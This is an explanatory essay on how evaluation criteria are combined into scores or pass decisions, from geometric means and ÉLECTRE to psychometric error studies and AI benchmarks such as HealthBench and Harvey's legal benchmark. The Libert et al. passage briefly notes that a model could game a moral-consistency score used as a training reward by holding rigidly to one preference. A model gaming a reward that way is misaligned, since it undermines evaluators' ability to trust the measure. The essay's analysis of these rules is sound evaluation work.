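Two AI evaluation papers from 2026 use a geometric mean because they regard all their criteria as necessary. Shukla, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models*, want to detect mathematical answers that are correct but rest on faulty working. For example, two arithmetic errors can cancel out. Their score combines four components:

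- whether each step is valid
- whether the working supports the answer, partly by changing a key step and checking that the answer changes
- whether the model reaches the same answer on repeated attempts
- whether the working behind that answer is also consistent

If one of four equally weighted components is 0 and the others are 0.9, the arithmetic mean is still about 0.68, so a model that gives the same wrong argument every time could earn a respectable score. Taking the minimum avoids this, but Shukla and colleagues object that one badly calibrated component can then determine the whole score. If all four components should be 0.9 but a faulty checker reports one as 0.45, the minimum falls to 0.45, whereas the geometric mean falls only to 0.76.

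The geometric mean follows from a set of conditions. A zero on any component must make the total zero, and a 1% change in a component must always change the total by the same percentage, whatever the current scores. The harmonic mean and the minimum also meet the first condition, but the second rules them out. Under the second condition, a fall from 0.2 to 0.1 lowers the total by the same percentage as a fall from 1.0 to 0.5, so someone who thinks the first fall is worse would have no reason to accept it.

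Shukla and colleagues score the validity of a solution's steps by combining the geometric mean with the minimum, so that a single fatal step in a long solution still counts heavily. They plan to compare their formula with the arithmetic mean, the minimum and a fitted model, but the paper reports no results from these tests.

In practice their formula adds a small constant, ε, to each score, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. The size of ε determines how much a zero on one criterion lowers the combined score. With five equally weighted criteria, four perfect scores and a zero give about 0.40 if ε is 0.01, but about 0.06 if ε is one in a million. UNDP similarly adds one year to everyone's total when it measures inequality in schooling.

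Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, test whether AI agents handle moral dilemmas consistently. In one of their three simulated situations, an agent detects a chemical leak but has instructions to wait for legal review. The score is

C = (S × M × D × max(0, P))^(1/4)

S is high if rewording the situation does not change the agent's decisions. M is high if the decisions shift in one direction, or not at all, as the stakes rise. D is high if the agent does not choose at random. P is measured on cases where everyone affected prefers the same option and the agent has permission to choose it. An agent that picks that option half the time gets P = 0, and max(0, P) sets any lower score to 0.

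Libert and colleagues chose the geometric mean because they consider a model unfit for alignment if it fails any one property, however well it does on the rest. They take the fourth root of the product to keep the score easy to read. An agent with 0.8 on all four components scores 0.8, while the product alone would be 0.41.

The nine models averaged between 0.53 and 0.75 over the three situations. That average is arithmetic, so a good result in one situation can still make up for a bad one in another. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 on the chemical leak and 0.21 on a dilemma about disclosing a financial company's data policies, but averaged 0.61 over all three. GPT-5.4 came last with 0.53. If the three situations were also combined with a geometric mean, GPT-5.4 would get 0.52 and move ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.51) and DeepSeek V4 Pro (0.50). An evaluator who rejects compensation between criteria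 should therefore check whether a later average allows it again.

Libert and colleagues advise against using the score as a training reward for now, because a model could raise S, M and D most easily by holding rigidly to one preference. They have not tested whether training would push models that way.

### Floors and priority orders

The mixed rule keeps the average but sets a minimum score for each required criterion, which Kujawski (2003), in *Multi-criteria decision analysis*, calls a "must". Unlike a geometric mean, these minimums let the evaluator specify which failures are dangerous. A minimum of 0.6 on referral rejects reply A however many criteria the rubric has, while a curt reply that refers the patient to hospital can still pass.

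With a floor, a tiny difference in score can decide whether a reply passes. A reply with 0.59 on referral fails and one with 0.60 passes, although few people could tell them apart. Above the floor, high scores on other criteria can still fully make up for a low one. A reply with 0.60 on referral and 1 on everything else averages 0.92, which beats a reply with 0.90 throughout. If that ordering seems wrong, the evaluator can combine the scores above the floor with a geometric mean, but in this example the order stays the same, at 0.903 against 0.900.

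A lexicographic order ranks outputs on the most important criterion and uses the next one only to break ties, as a dictionary orders words by first letter, then by second. If referral is the most important criterion, reply B beats reply A, and no improvement in A's other scores can change that.

Kujawski's main example, the women's figure skating at the 2002 Winter Olympics, includes a step of this kind. The rules added half of each skater's placing in the short programme to her placing in the long one, and the lowest total won. Sarah Hughes came fourth in the short programme and first in the long one, and Irina Slutskaya came second in both, so they tied on 3.0 points. The long programme broke the tie, and Hughes won the gold medal. Kujawski also tried averaging the judges' marks and, separately, multiplying them. Both methods put Slutskaya first and Hughes third, though the differences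 were too small to be meaningful.

With graded scores, a lexicographic order can be far too strict. A reply that scores 0.71 on referral beats one that scores 0.70, even if it is worse in every other way. Treating small differences as ties prevents this but can produce a cycle. Suppose referral scores within 0.1 of each other count as tied, and clarity breaks the tie. Three replies score 0.70, 0.76 and 0.82 on referral, and the lower a reply's referral score, the clearer it is. The 0.70 reply beats the 0.76 reply on clarity, and the 0.76 reply beats the 0.82 reply on clarity. But the 0.82 reply beats the 0.70 reply on referral, so there is no best reply. Sorting referral scores into fixed bands avoids the cycle, but a tiny difference can still decide the comparison when two scores fall on either side of a band's edge.

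### Concordance and vetoes

ÉLECTRE is a family of methods that the French analyst Bernard Roy began developing in the 1960s. Each criterion counts somewhat like a vote, and some criteria also carry a veto. The methods test whether option a is at least as good as option b, in which case a "outranks" b. The simplest version does this in two steps.

The concordance step adds the weights of the criteria on which a scores at least as well as b. The total must reach a required level, s. According to *Optimization by Hybridization of a Genetic Algorithm with the PROMOTHEE Method* (2020), analysts usually set s between 0.5 and 1 minus the smallest weight. With five equal weights, that range is 0.5 to 0.8.

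In the discordance step, each criterion j can have a veto threshold, vⱼ. If b scores more than vⱼ higher than a on that criterion, a does not outrank b, however many other criteria favour a.

For the original replies A and B, let s be 0.7 and the veto threshold on referral be 0.5. A scores at least as well as B on four of the five criteria, so its concordance is 0.8, which is above s. But B scores 0.7 higher on referral, so the veto applies and A does not outrank B. B scores at least as well as A only on referral, so its concordance is 0.2, which is below s. Since neither reply outranks the other, they are incomparable.

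That answer may be accurate, but a developer who has to choose one of them still needs another rule. Outranking can also produce cycles, as majority voting can. With three equally weighted criteria and s = 0.6, if three options score (3, 1, 2), (2, 3, 1) and (1, 2, 3), the first outranks the second, the second outranks the third, and the third outranks the first.

For a pass decision, the analyst can compare each option with a fixed standard instead of with other options. This version is called ÉLECTRE TRI. In *Elicitation of the parameters of a multi-criteria sorting model* (2026), the veto threshold is the largest shortfall from the standard that the analyst will tolerate on a criterion. Suppose the standard is 0.6 on all five criteria, again with s = 0.7 and a veto threshold of 0.5 on referral:

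- Reply A meets the standard on four criteria, but its shortfall on referral is 0.6, so it fails.
- Reply B meets the standard on all five and passes.
- A reply with 0.5 on referral and 1 elsewhere has a concordance of 0.8 and a shortfall of only 0.1, so it passes. A floor of 0.6 would have rejected it.

Concordance ignores how far a criterion exceeds the standard. A reply scoring 0.6 on the other four criteria would pass just as one scoring 1 would, so scoring further above the standard on some criteria never makes up for falling short on another. Setting s = 1 gives the conjunctive rule. With equal weights and no vetoes, ÉLECTRE TRI becomes Kohli and Jedidi's counting rule.

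With a veto threshold, too, a small change in one criterion's score can flip the result. *A theoretical look at ELECTRE TRI-nB and related sorting models* (2020) describes how a later version, ÉLECTRE III, makes the veto gradual. Each criterion's discordance d rises from 0 to 1 between two thresholds. The method multiplies the concordance c by (1 − d)/(1 − c) for each criterion whose d exceeds c, which gives a "credibility" between 0 and 1.

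Suppose discordance on referral, d, starts at a shortfall of 0.1 and reaches 1 at a shortfall of 0.5. A reply meets the standard of 0.6 on everything else, so c = 0.8. If it scores 0.3 on referral, d is 0.5 and credibility stays at 0.8. If it scores 0.15, d is 0.875 and credibility drops to 0.8 × 0.125/0.2 = 0.5. If it scores 0.1, credibility is zero.

The analyst still has to choose a minimum credibility for the reply to pass. *Differentially Private Rankings via Outranking Methods and Performance Data Aggregation* (2025) gives 0.5 to 1 as the usual range. With a minimum of 0.7, the reply passes with a referral score of 0.17 and fails just below that. So there is still a sharp cutoff, and it is dangerously low for an emergency referral. The analyst would need much tighter thresholds on referral than on tone, which means choosing several more numbers for each criterion.

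### Interacting criteria

All these rules attach fixed weights or thresholds to individual criteria. An ordered weighted average instead sorts each output's scores from lowest to highest and weights them by position. Putting all the weight on the lowest position gives the minimum, and equal weights give the ordinary mean. With half the weight on the lowest score and the rest shared equally, reply A (with 0.1 on referral) gets 0.55, below reply B's 0.70. Like the geometric mean, this rule penalises a low score on any criterion.

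The Choquet integral gives a value to every combination of criteria, so the value of one can depend on another. Suppose accuracy alone is worth 0.7, clarity alone is worth 0, and both together are worth 1. A reply that scores a for accuracy and c for clarity then gets a total of 0.7a + 0.3 × min(a, c). Clarity adds up to 0.3 to an accurate reply and nothing to a completely inaccurate one. It can never lower the total, because the standard version requires that adding a criterion never reduces a combination's value. The rule therefore only partly handles a reply that recommends a dangerous dose, where a clear explanation increases the danger.

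ÉLECTRE has a similar extension. *A theoretical look at ordinal classification methods based on comparing actions* (2021) describes a form of concordance that rises when two mutually reinforcing criteria both favour an option, and falls when a criterion in favour conflicts with one against. With this form, an evaluator could give an output less credit for clarity when accuracy counts against that output.

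A full Choquet integral is hard to specify because it needs a value for every combination of criteria except the empty set and the full set. That means 30 values for five criteria and 16,382 for fourteen. Analysts usually allow only pairs of criteria to interact, which reduces the fourteen-criterion case to 105 parameters, or 104 once the total is fixed at 1.

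## What errors does each rule make when scores are imprecise?

The rules described so far treat every score as exact, but an LLM judge that gives a reply 0.59 might give it 0.62 on a second reading. Examiners have studied this problem for much longer than AI researchers have, because a few unlucky marks can end a student's degree.

Test theorists define a student's true score as the average the student would get over endless repetitions of the same test, starting fresh each time. The score on any one occasion is

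X = T + E

where T is the true score and E is measurement error, such as the effect of a lucky guess or a bad night's sleep. The errors average zero and do not correlate with true scores, so the variance of X is the variance of T plus the variance of E. Reliability is the share that comes from true scores:

reliability = var(T) / (var(T) + var(E))

Suppose a test has a reliability of 0.75 and students' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. The measurement errors then have a standard deviation of 5 points. If the errors are normally distributed, a student with a true score of 65 has a 16% chance of scoring below a pass mark of 60, a false fail. A student with a true score of 55 has the same chance of a false pass.

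### Why an average is more reliable

When a student takes several tests, good luck on one tends to cancel bad luck on another. If the errors are independent and equally variable, the error in an average of n tests has 1/n the variance of the error in one test. Yocarini (2019) notes in *Testing in Higher Education* that supporters of compensation between university courses often use this argument.

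The spread of true scores also shrinks when tests are averaged, however, and by how much depends on how closely the tests are related. For n tests with the same reliability r and the same variance, whose true scores all have a correlation of ρ with one another, the definition above gives

reliability of the average = r(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / (r(1 + (n − 1)ρ) + 1 − r)

With eight tests of reliability 0.6, the average has a reliability of 0.90 if ρ is 0.7 and 0.82 if ρ is 0.3. If ρ is 0, the average is no more reliable than a single test. Averaging reduces the luck in each student's score, but it also brings students' true averages closer together, because strengths and weaknesses in unrelated subjects cancel out as luck does. With only two tests and a ρ of 0.3, the average has a reliability of 0.66. *Estimating the Reliability of Composite Scores* (He, 2009), a report for the English examinations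 regulator Ofqual, covers several other ways to estimate the reliability of combined scores.

Yocarini adds that the assumption of equal errors does not hold in real courses. Some examinations are better than others, and weak students guess more on multiple-choice tests, so luck affects their scores more. A first-year programme may also have too few tests for the errors to cancel.

### Lord's case against separate cut-offs

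Under a conjunctive rule, the other scores cannot offset an unlucky score on one test. In *Cutting scores and errors of measurement* (1962), the psychometrician Frederic Lord showed that this makes separate cut-offs a poor way to select people, and concluded that the arguments for them are "theoretically inapplicable" when the scores contain error. Yocarini explains that this result holds even if the true standard is itself conjunctive. Lord reached the same conclusions with a different mathematical model in *Cutting Scores and Errors of Measurement—a Second Case* (1962).

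Suppose a job requires a true score of at least 60 on each of two unrelated tests, the errors have a standard deviation of 5, and we know nothing about the candidates except their scores. A candidate who scores 59 and 95 has a 42% chance of meeting both requirements, because only the first is in doubt. A candidate who scores 61 on both tests has a 58% chance of meeting each requirement, but only a 34% chance of meeting both. Cut-offs at 60 reject the first candidate and accept the second, who is less likely to be suitable.

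A better rule accepts anyone whose chance of meeting both requirements is high enough. If the employer wants at least a 50% chance, a candidate with equal scores needs about 63 on each test, while one with a near-perfect score on one test needs only 60 on the other. A high score on one test therefore makes up for very little on the other. A candidate who scores 50 and 95 has about a 2% chance of meeting both requirements, and a higher score on the second test would not help.

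A high score on one test can make up for more of a low score on another when the tests measure related abilities, because each score is then evidence about both abilities. Suppose two tests have equally variable scores, a reliability of 0.6 each, and true scores with a correlation of 0.7. The best linear estimate of someone's true score on the first test weights their score on that test by 0.51 and their score on the second by 0.20. A candidate who scores one point lower on the first test therefore needs 2.5 more points on the second to get the same estimate. If each test has a reliability of 0.9, the weights are 0.83 and 0.10, and the candidate needs about eight more points.

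Lord's result therefore supports letting high scores offset a low one when the low score may be due to chance, but not when the examiner is sure of the failure. If a judge has correctly found that reply A contains no emergency referral, four perfect scores on other criteria are not evidence that it contains one.

### Counting errors in decisions

To compare rules, an examiner needs to know how often each one gives the wrong decision, but nobody can observe a true score. Karen Douglas addressed this with simulated students. Douglas, in *A General Method for Estimating the Classification Reliability of Complex Decisions*, describes a method with four steps:

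1. Fit a measurement model to real scores. In the simplest case, this means estimating how true scores vary on each test, how they correlate across tests, and how much error each test adds.
2. Simulate observed scores by adding random errors to true scores drawn from the model.
3. Apply the decision rule to both the true and the observed scores, and count how often the two decisions agree. This measures accuracy. To measure consistency, apply the rule to two sets of observed scores for the same students.
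4. Summarise the agreement, for example with Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

The method works for any rule a computer can apply, including mixed rules and rules with retakes. Douglas and Mislevy (2010) later published the method in a journal article, *Estimating Classification Accuracy for Complex Decision Rules Based on Multiple Scores*. In Douglas's simulations, adding the scores worked well under almost all conditions. According to Yocarini, Douglas and Mislevy found more false passes and more false fails under a conjunctive rule than under a compensatory one, and the difference grew with the number of tests.

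False fails increase with the number of tests because the chances of passing each test multiply. If a qualified student has a 95% chance of passing each test and the errors are independent, the chance of passing all of them is 66% with eight tests and 54% with twelve. Under a disjunctive rule, adding tests increases false passes instead. An unqualified student with a 5% chance of passing each of eight tests has a 34% chance of passing at least one.

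McBee and colleagues studied such errors in the selection of gifted pupils, where a false fail is a gifted child who is not admitted to a programme. Yocarini reports that a procedure they studied, which combined "and" and "or" steps, made more errors when the tests were less reliable or less closely related, and that it missed gifted children more often than it admitted others by mistake.

With a "mean" rule, false passes can instead be more likely than false fails. Hambleton and Slater (1997), in *Reliability of Credentialing Examinations and the Impact of Scoring Models*, examined tests for professional credentials. According to Yocarini's summary, this was true in their simulation under both a compensatory rule and a mixed one. Hambleton and Slater also stress that examiners need an estimate of the error near the pass mark, since a large error matters little for a candidate far above it.

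### Three examinations in Heidelberg

*The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components* (Möltner, Tımbıl and Jünger, 2015) applied Douglas and Mislevy's method to 147 medical students at Heidelberg University. The students had to pass a written examination in internal and general medicine, another in clinical chemistry, and a practical examination with a series of stations. Each examination had a reliability above 0.75. Seven students failed at least one, close to the 7.8 that the fitted model predicted.

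Even so, the joint decision had a κ of only 0.49 for accuracy and 0.47 for consistency. The table converts the estimated proportions into numbers per 1,000 students. A qualified student is one whose true score meets the standard on all three components. The right-hand columns show the results when students are allowed two retakes of each component.

| Per 1,000 students | Pass, no retakes | Fail, no retakes | Pass, with retakes | Fail, with retakes |
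|---|---|---|---|---|
| 977 qualified | 943 | 34 | 975 | 2 |
| 23 unqualified | 4 | 19 | 12 | 11 |

Without retakes, the decision is right for about 96% of students, but passing everyone without an examination would be right for 97.7%. κ is much lower than 96% because it discounts the agreement that comes from nearly all students passing. The examinations fail 19 of the 23 unqualified students, but they also fail 34 qualified ones, so only 36% of the students who fail are unqualified.

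Möltner and colleagues explain that when few students fail, most of the unqualified students are just below the standard, so a little luck is enough for them to pass. Most exam questions also separate typical students from one another, and few help to tell a barely adequate student from a barely inadequate one. An exam can therefore be highly reliable for the whole group and still lead to poor decisions at the pass mark.

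Retakes turn each component into a disjunctive rule, because a student needs to pass only one of three attempts. They almost eliminate false fails, but raise the share of unqualified students who pass from 17% to 53%. The 53% figure assumes that students learn nothing between attempts. Some would study and become qualified, so the real share is probably lower.

Möltner and colleagues also tested the common claim that, under a conjunctive rule, the least reliable score controls who passes, which they quote from Zieky and Perie's guide to setting pass marks. The Heidelberg results only partly fit this claim. The κ for the accuracy of the joint decision was about as high as for the best single examination. On each examination, about a third of the unqualified students passed, but only 17% of unqualified students passed all three, since a student who gets lucky on one can still fail another.

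The method's assumptions could make these estimates too high or too low. It assumes measurement error is the same at every score, which makes decisions look too accurate if the error is larger near the pass mark. Transforming the scores to fit a normal distribution also moved the weakest students closer to the pass mark. This could make decisions look less accurate than they are, because the model counts some of these students as borderline even though the examinations identify them easily.

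### A simulated first year in Rotterdam

Yocarini compared fifteen rules, rather than the one examined in the Heidelberg study, using examination data from 821 first-year psychology students at Erasmus University Rotterdam. In 2011 the university began letting these students offset a low grade in one course with a high grade in another. Dutch grades run from 1 to 10, and the programme required an average of 6.0 with no grade below 4.0.

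The simulation generated 500 data sets of 2,000 students for each of 144 conditions. The conditions combined four levels of correlation between tests, three levels of reliability (0.4, 0.6 and 0.8), either eight or twelve tests, and six retake policies, from no retakes to a retake allowed on every test. Students retook a test only when they fell short, gained half a point in true score before the second attempt, and kept the higher of the two grades.

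The table gives averages over all 144 conditions. The false fail rate is the share of truly qualified students who fail, and the false pass rate is the share of truly unqualified students who pass.

| Requirement | All wrong decisions | False fail rate | False pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 5.5 | 6% | 2% | 62% |
| Average of 5.5, no grade below 4 | 17% | 14% | 41% |
| Average of 5.5, no grade below 5 | 26% | 26% | 29% |
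| At least 5.5 in every course | 24% | 31% | 21% |
| Average of 6.5 | 23% | 5% | 44% |
| Average of 6.5, no grade below 4 | 22% | 10% | 38% |
| Average of 6.5, no grade below 5 | 23% | 20% | 28% |
| At least 6.5 in every course | 10% | 42% | 7% |

At both cut-offs, raising the minimum grade produces more false fails and fewer false passes. Averaging makes fewer total errors at a cut-off of 5.5 (6%, against 24% for the conjunctive rule), but the conjunctive rule makes fewer at 6.5 (10%, against 23% for averaging).

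This reversal comes mostly from how many students truly qualify. The rates in the table imply that roughly 93% of the simulated students have a true average of at least 5.5, while only about 9% truly reach 6.5 in every course. Passing everyone under the first rule would be wrong for about 7% of students, and failing everyone under the second for about 9%, which is close to the rules' own error rates of 6% and 10%. By contrast, the students' mean grade was about 6.5, so requiring an average of 6.5 puts the cut-off where students are most concentrated and small errors change the most decisions.

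The same effect may explain why total error often depended more on test reliability under averaging than under a conjunctive rule, the opposite of what Yocarini had predicted. With a cut-off of 6.5, raising reliability from 0.4 to 0.8 cut the error from 32% to 15% under averaging, but only from 12% to 8% under the conjunctive rule.

Retakes account for much of the 62% false pass rate. Without them, requiring an average of 5.5 gives a false pass rate of 30% and a false fail rate of 5%. If students may retake every test once, the false pass rate rises to 89%. Requiring 5.5 in every course gives a false pass rate of 5% and a false fail rate of 55% without retakes. Allowing one retake of every test raises the false pass rate to 31% and lowers the false fail rate to 24%. The figures without retakes are the relevant ones for an evaluator who judges each output only once.

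Yocarini warns against relying on the exact values, which come from one programme. The simulation also assumes that students study the same way under every rule, but real students might neglect a difficult course if they know another can make up for it.

### Judging the rules by one standard

Yocarini's simulation code counts a decision as an error if it differs from the one the same rule would give using the student's true scores. A student with true grades of 9 in seven courses and 2 in statistics has a true average of 8.1, so passing this student is correct under the average rule. It is a false pass under the conjunctive rule, which requires the true grade in every course to meet the minimum.

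The figures therefore measure how closely each rule's verdicts on imprecise scores match the verdicts it would give on exact scores. They do not measure the harm that averaging does by hiding a serious weakness, so passing reply A with a mean of 0.80 does not count as an error.

Comparing the harm done by each rule requires judging both by the same standard. Suppose candidates take four tests and are qualified only if their true score is at least 60 on each. The errors in their measured scores are independent, with a standard deviation of 5. The table shows the chance that each of three candidates passes under different rules. Only the first candidate is qualified.

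| Rule applied to observed scores | True scores 65, 65, 65, 65 | True scores 90, 90, 90, 57 | True scores 90, 90, 90, 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of at least 60 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| At least 60 on every test | 50% | 27% | under 0.1% |
| At least 55 on every test | 91% | 66% | 0.1% |

Averaging almost always passes the qualified candidate, but it also passes the one with a true score of 40. Floors at 60 reject that candidate, but they also reject the qualified one half the time. Lowering the floors to 55 prevents most of those wrongful rejections and still rejects the candidate with 40, but the candidate with 57 now passes about two times in three.

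Whether those errors are acceptable depends on how serious a wrong decision is when the true score is close to the pass mark. Mehrens (1990), in *Assessing the Quality of Teacher Assessment Tests*, discusses this for teacher licensing tests. The usual measures of decision reliability treat every wrong decision as equally serious. One argument for this is that a wrong decision affects the candidate just as much whether the true score is near the pass mark or far from it. But Mehrens points out that, since licensing is meant to protect the public, passing someone far below the standard could do more harm than passing someone one point below it.

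Some measures therefore weight errors by the square of the distance from the pass mark. On the failed test, the candidate with 57 is 3 points short and the one with 40 is 20 short, so the weights would be 9 and 400. An examiner who accepts those weights would probably prefer floors at 55. But if 57 on a test of drug doses meant a doctor might kill a patient, the examiner would have to keep the floor at 60 or raise it, and accept more false fails.

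None of this determines which scores should compensate for one another. Rogers and Ricker (2006), in *Epilogue*, say that using a total score alone assumes that the test measures one main ability, or several that can compensate for one another and so effectively act as one. They recommend considering a conjunctive rule if candidates need minimum competence in each area, and note that such a rule also shows where a candidate is weak. They warn that more candidates will probably fail under it, and that policymakers and parents may not accept this.

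Yocarini similarly recommends letting a good grade offset a poor one within groups of closely related courses. Introductory psychology courses may be interchangeable enough for this, but specialised master's courses are not. In her simulations, the choice of rule made less difference to accuracy when the tests were highly correlated.

Adding a floor for one part of an examination also changes how accurately the examiner must measure that part. Mehrens notes that when only the total score decides who gets a licence, the low reliability of scores on separate parts is irrelevant. Once a part has its own floor, errors in its score can decide who passes. To focus effort on the doubtful cases, Möltner and colleagues suggest setting a high pass mark on an ordinary examination, so that very few unqualified students pass, and giving everyone below that mark a second test with questions chosen to separate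 the barely qualified from the unqualified. They concede that universities would find this difficult to organise.

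## How do AI benchmarks turn criterion verdicts into a score or a pass?

AI benchmarks use much the same rules as examiners, but some of their rubrics are so long that the choice of rule greatly changes the results. The medical students in Heidelberg had to pass three examinations, while an AI agent has to meet about 60 criteria to pass a single task on Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, a test of legal work.

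### Points and penalties

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests chatbots on 5,000 conversations about health. Physicians wrote the rubrics and gave each criterion between −10 and 10 points. Positive points reward helpful content, and negative points penalise harmful or misleading content. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) sets out the formula for a reply:

score = (positive points earned − penalty points incurred) / (all positive points available)

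*Autorubric* offers the same formula for rubrics with negative weights, and the formula is still compensatory. Suppose the rubric for the patient with chest pain has 40 positive points. A reply earns 10 for telling the patient to call an ambulance, 8 for explaining the possible causes, 7 for asking about other symptoms, and 5 each for saying what to do while waiting, using plain language and being kind. It loses 10 for recommending a dangerous dose of a painkiller.

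One reply meets the first four criteria but is cold and full of jargon, so it scores 30/40, or 0.75. Another meets all six but recommends the dangerous dose. It scores (40 − 10)/40, which is also 0.75, because the points for plain language and kindness offset the penalty for the dose.

Since no penalty can exceed 10 points, a single penalty lowers the score less on a longer rubric. The largest penalty lowers the score by 0.25 when 40 positive points are available, but by only 0.10 when 100 are. A physician who wanted one harmful statement to give a reply a low score on the 100-point rubric would have to penalise the same harm several times.

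A reply with heavy penalties can score below zero, and sources differ on how to handle this. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), which follows OpenAI's protocol, includes negative scores in the average and limits only the final mean to between 0 and 1. The pseudocode in *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* raises each negative score to 0 before averaging. If nine replies score 0.6 and a tenth scores −0.5, the mean is 0.49 under the first method and 0.54 under the second. Under the second method, further harm in a reply that has already reached zero doesn't lower its score.

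HealthBench Professional, a later benchmark, adjusts each reply's score for length, and *InclusionMed* (2026) applies this adjustment before averaging. Without it, a points rubric can favour long replies, because every extra sentence is another chance to earn points. Negative scores again count in full, and limits apply only to the final mean.

*InclusionMed* reports HealthBench Professional and four other medical benchmarks on a scale of 0 to 100, but the scores mean different things. HealthBench Professional gives partial credit, while PhysicianBench counts a case only if the agent passes every checkpoint. A PhysicianBench score of 40 therefore means that the agent passed every checkpoint in 40% of cases.

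### Requiring every criterion

*Open-Sourcing Harvey’s Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes a benchmark from Harvey, which sells AI software to law firms. An agent completes a task only if it meets every criterion in that task's rubric. In each of the 1,250 tasks, the agent gets a short instruction and a client's files, and has to produce a document that a lawyer could review. In one task, the agent reads the contracts of a company that is about to be sold and reports which ones contain terms that apply when the owner changes. The rubric for that task has 57 criteria on nine legal issues, with four to nine criteria per issue. The benchmark has more than 75,000 criteria in total, or about 60 per task.

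Harvey keeps a separate set of 120 tasks private. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3% of criteria on these tasks but passed 27.1% of them, the highest pass rate of the 44 models listed. GPT-6.2 Astra met 94.6% of criteria and passed 16.3% of tasks. Earlier in the year, Harvey (2026) reported a pass rate of 11.7% for Claude Opus 5.

Even these figures involve some averaging. Two LLM judges grade every task, and the final score is the mean of their pass rates, so a task that only one judge passes counts as half a pass. For the criterion pass rate, Vals AI used to count a criterion only if both judges passed it. It now averages the share of criteria each judge passes, which gives a higher figure for the same work.

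*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule with much shorter rubrics. Its 480 tasks come from investment banking, consulting and law, and each has one to ten criteria, with an average of 4.06. The experts who wrote the rubrics included only criteria that an output must meet for the task to be complete. The best of the eight agents, Gemini 3 Flash, passed 24.0% of tasks and met an average of 39.5% of the criteria per task.

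*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tests personal assistants on everyday tasks and passes a run only if it meets every criterion. An LLM judge grades 90 of the 100 tasks, with a median of 7.5 criteria each. One task asks for a restaurant that four people can reach, afford and eat at, and for the names of the files that the decision on budget and timing was based on. Of 531 runs, 522 chose the right restaurant, but only 152 passed. Another 331 failed only because they did not name the right files, and they got the same result as a run that recommended a restaurant closed for a private party. The user had asked for the file names, so the criterion is fair, but few people would consider the two failures equally bad.

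The strict rule catches some failures that a correctness score would miss. More than half of the criteria in the judged tasks concern safety, such as not revealing private information. Of the 26,151 runs that met every correctness criterion, 2,589 (9.9%) failed a safety criterion. But not all of these runs did something harmful. Koc and colleagues examined the ten safety criteria that agents failed most often in the tasks chosen for public release, and judged that an answer that leaves the subject out also fails six of them, so those six partly measure completeness.

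An all-pass rule has no weights, so the only way to make a criterion count for less is to remove it. When Koc and colleagues removed the criteria about naming sources and avoiding out-of-date information, GPT-6 Astra's pass rate rose from 62.5% to 74.7% and GPT-6 Luna's from 18.8% to 38.4%.

### How can an agent meet 96% of criteria and fail most tasks?

If an agent met each of n criteria independently with probability p, its chance of meeting them all would be pⁿ. The table compares this prediction with the actual pass rates. Vals AI doesn't say how many criteria the 120 private tasks have, so the first two rows use 60, the average for Harvey's whole benchmark.

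| Agent and benchmark | Criteria met | Criteria per task | Pass rate if failures were independent | Actual pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon, Harvey's benchmark | 96.3% | 60 | 10% | 27.1% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Harvey's benchmark | 94.6% | 60 | 4% | 16.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, APEX-Agents | 39.5% | 4 | 2% | 24.0% |

All three agents pass more tasks than they would if their failures on different criteria were independent. This is probably because failures cluster, with many in some tasks and none in others. In Harvey's contract task, for example, an agent that overlooks one legal issue could fail every criterion on that issue.

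An agent that meets 96.3% of criteria could in principle pass anywhere from none of the tasks to 96.3% of them, depending on how the unmet criteria cluster across tasks.

But the figures for Harvey's benchmark do not prove that failures cluster, because rubrics of unequal length would have the same effect. If half the tasks had 20 criteria and half had 100, the average would still be 60. If failures were independent, the pass rates would then be 25% for Gemini 4 Argon and 17% for GPT-6.2 Astra, close to the real figures. Nearly all the passes would come from the tasks with 20 criteria.

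APEX-Agents provides better evidence that failed criteria cluster in the same tasks. Differences in rubric length could explain a 24% pass rate there only if about six in ten tasks had a single criterion and the rest had about nine. More likely, an agent that opens the wrong file or makes a mistake early in a calculation gets several of the required figures wrong together.

On Harvey's benchmark, most failed tasks seem to miss only a few criteria. With 60 criteria per task, Gemini 4 Argon would miss about 2.2 of them on average. All the misses fall on the 73% of tasks that it fails, so the average failed document would miss about three criteria and meet the other 57. Some of those misses could be the judge's mistakes.

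An all-pass rule also magnifies small differences between strong agents. Gemini 4 Argon leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 1.7 percentage points in criteria met but by almost 11 in tasks passed. If failures were independent, an agent would have to meet 98.9% of the criteria to pass half of the tasks.

### Letting only serious failures block a pass

Heiner, Niebres and colleagues (2026), in *sudo L7*, test coding agents on 60 requests of the kind that senior engineers receive, such as "make this faster". The rubrics contain 1,287 criteria, and their authors give most of them one of four severities:

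- crux, the point of the task (69 criteria)
- critical, where a miss sinks the work (305)
- major, where a miss may sink the work (632)
- minor, which is worth getting right but rarely decisive (191)

The other 90 criteria earn extra credit. An attempt passes only if it fully meets every crux and critical criterion, so 374 of the 1,287 are gating criteria.

Requiring only the gating criteria is much more lenient than requiring every criterion. A task has about 20 criteria apart from extra credit, and about six of them are gating. An agent that met each criterion independently with probability 0.9 would pass 53% of attempts if it had to meet only the six gating criteria, but 12% if it had to meet all 20.

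The grader is an AI agent that reads the transcript, inspects the code and runs it. It never sees the severities, so they cannot influence its verdicts. Heiner and colleagues apply the severities only afterwards, so they can also rescore old verdicts under another rule without rerunning the grader.

In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 passed 52.2% of attempts, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 50.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 46.1%. GPT-6.1 Sol came next with 33.9%, and 13 of the 19 models passed at most 18.9%. With only 60 tasks, the 95% margin of error on a pass rate of 50% is between 7 and 13 points, so the differences among the top three could be due to chance.

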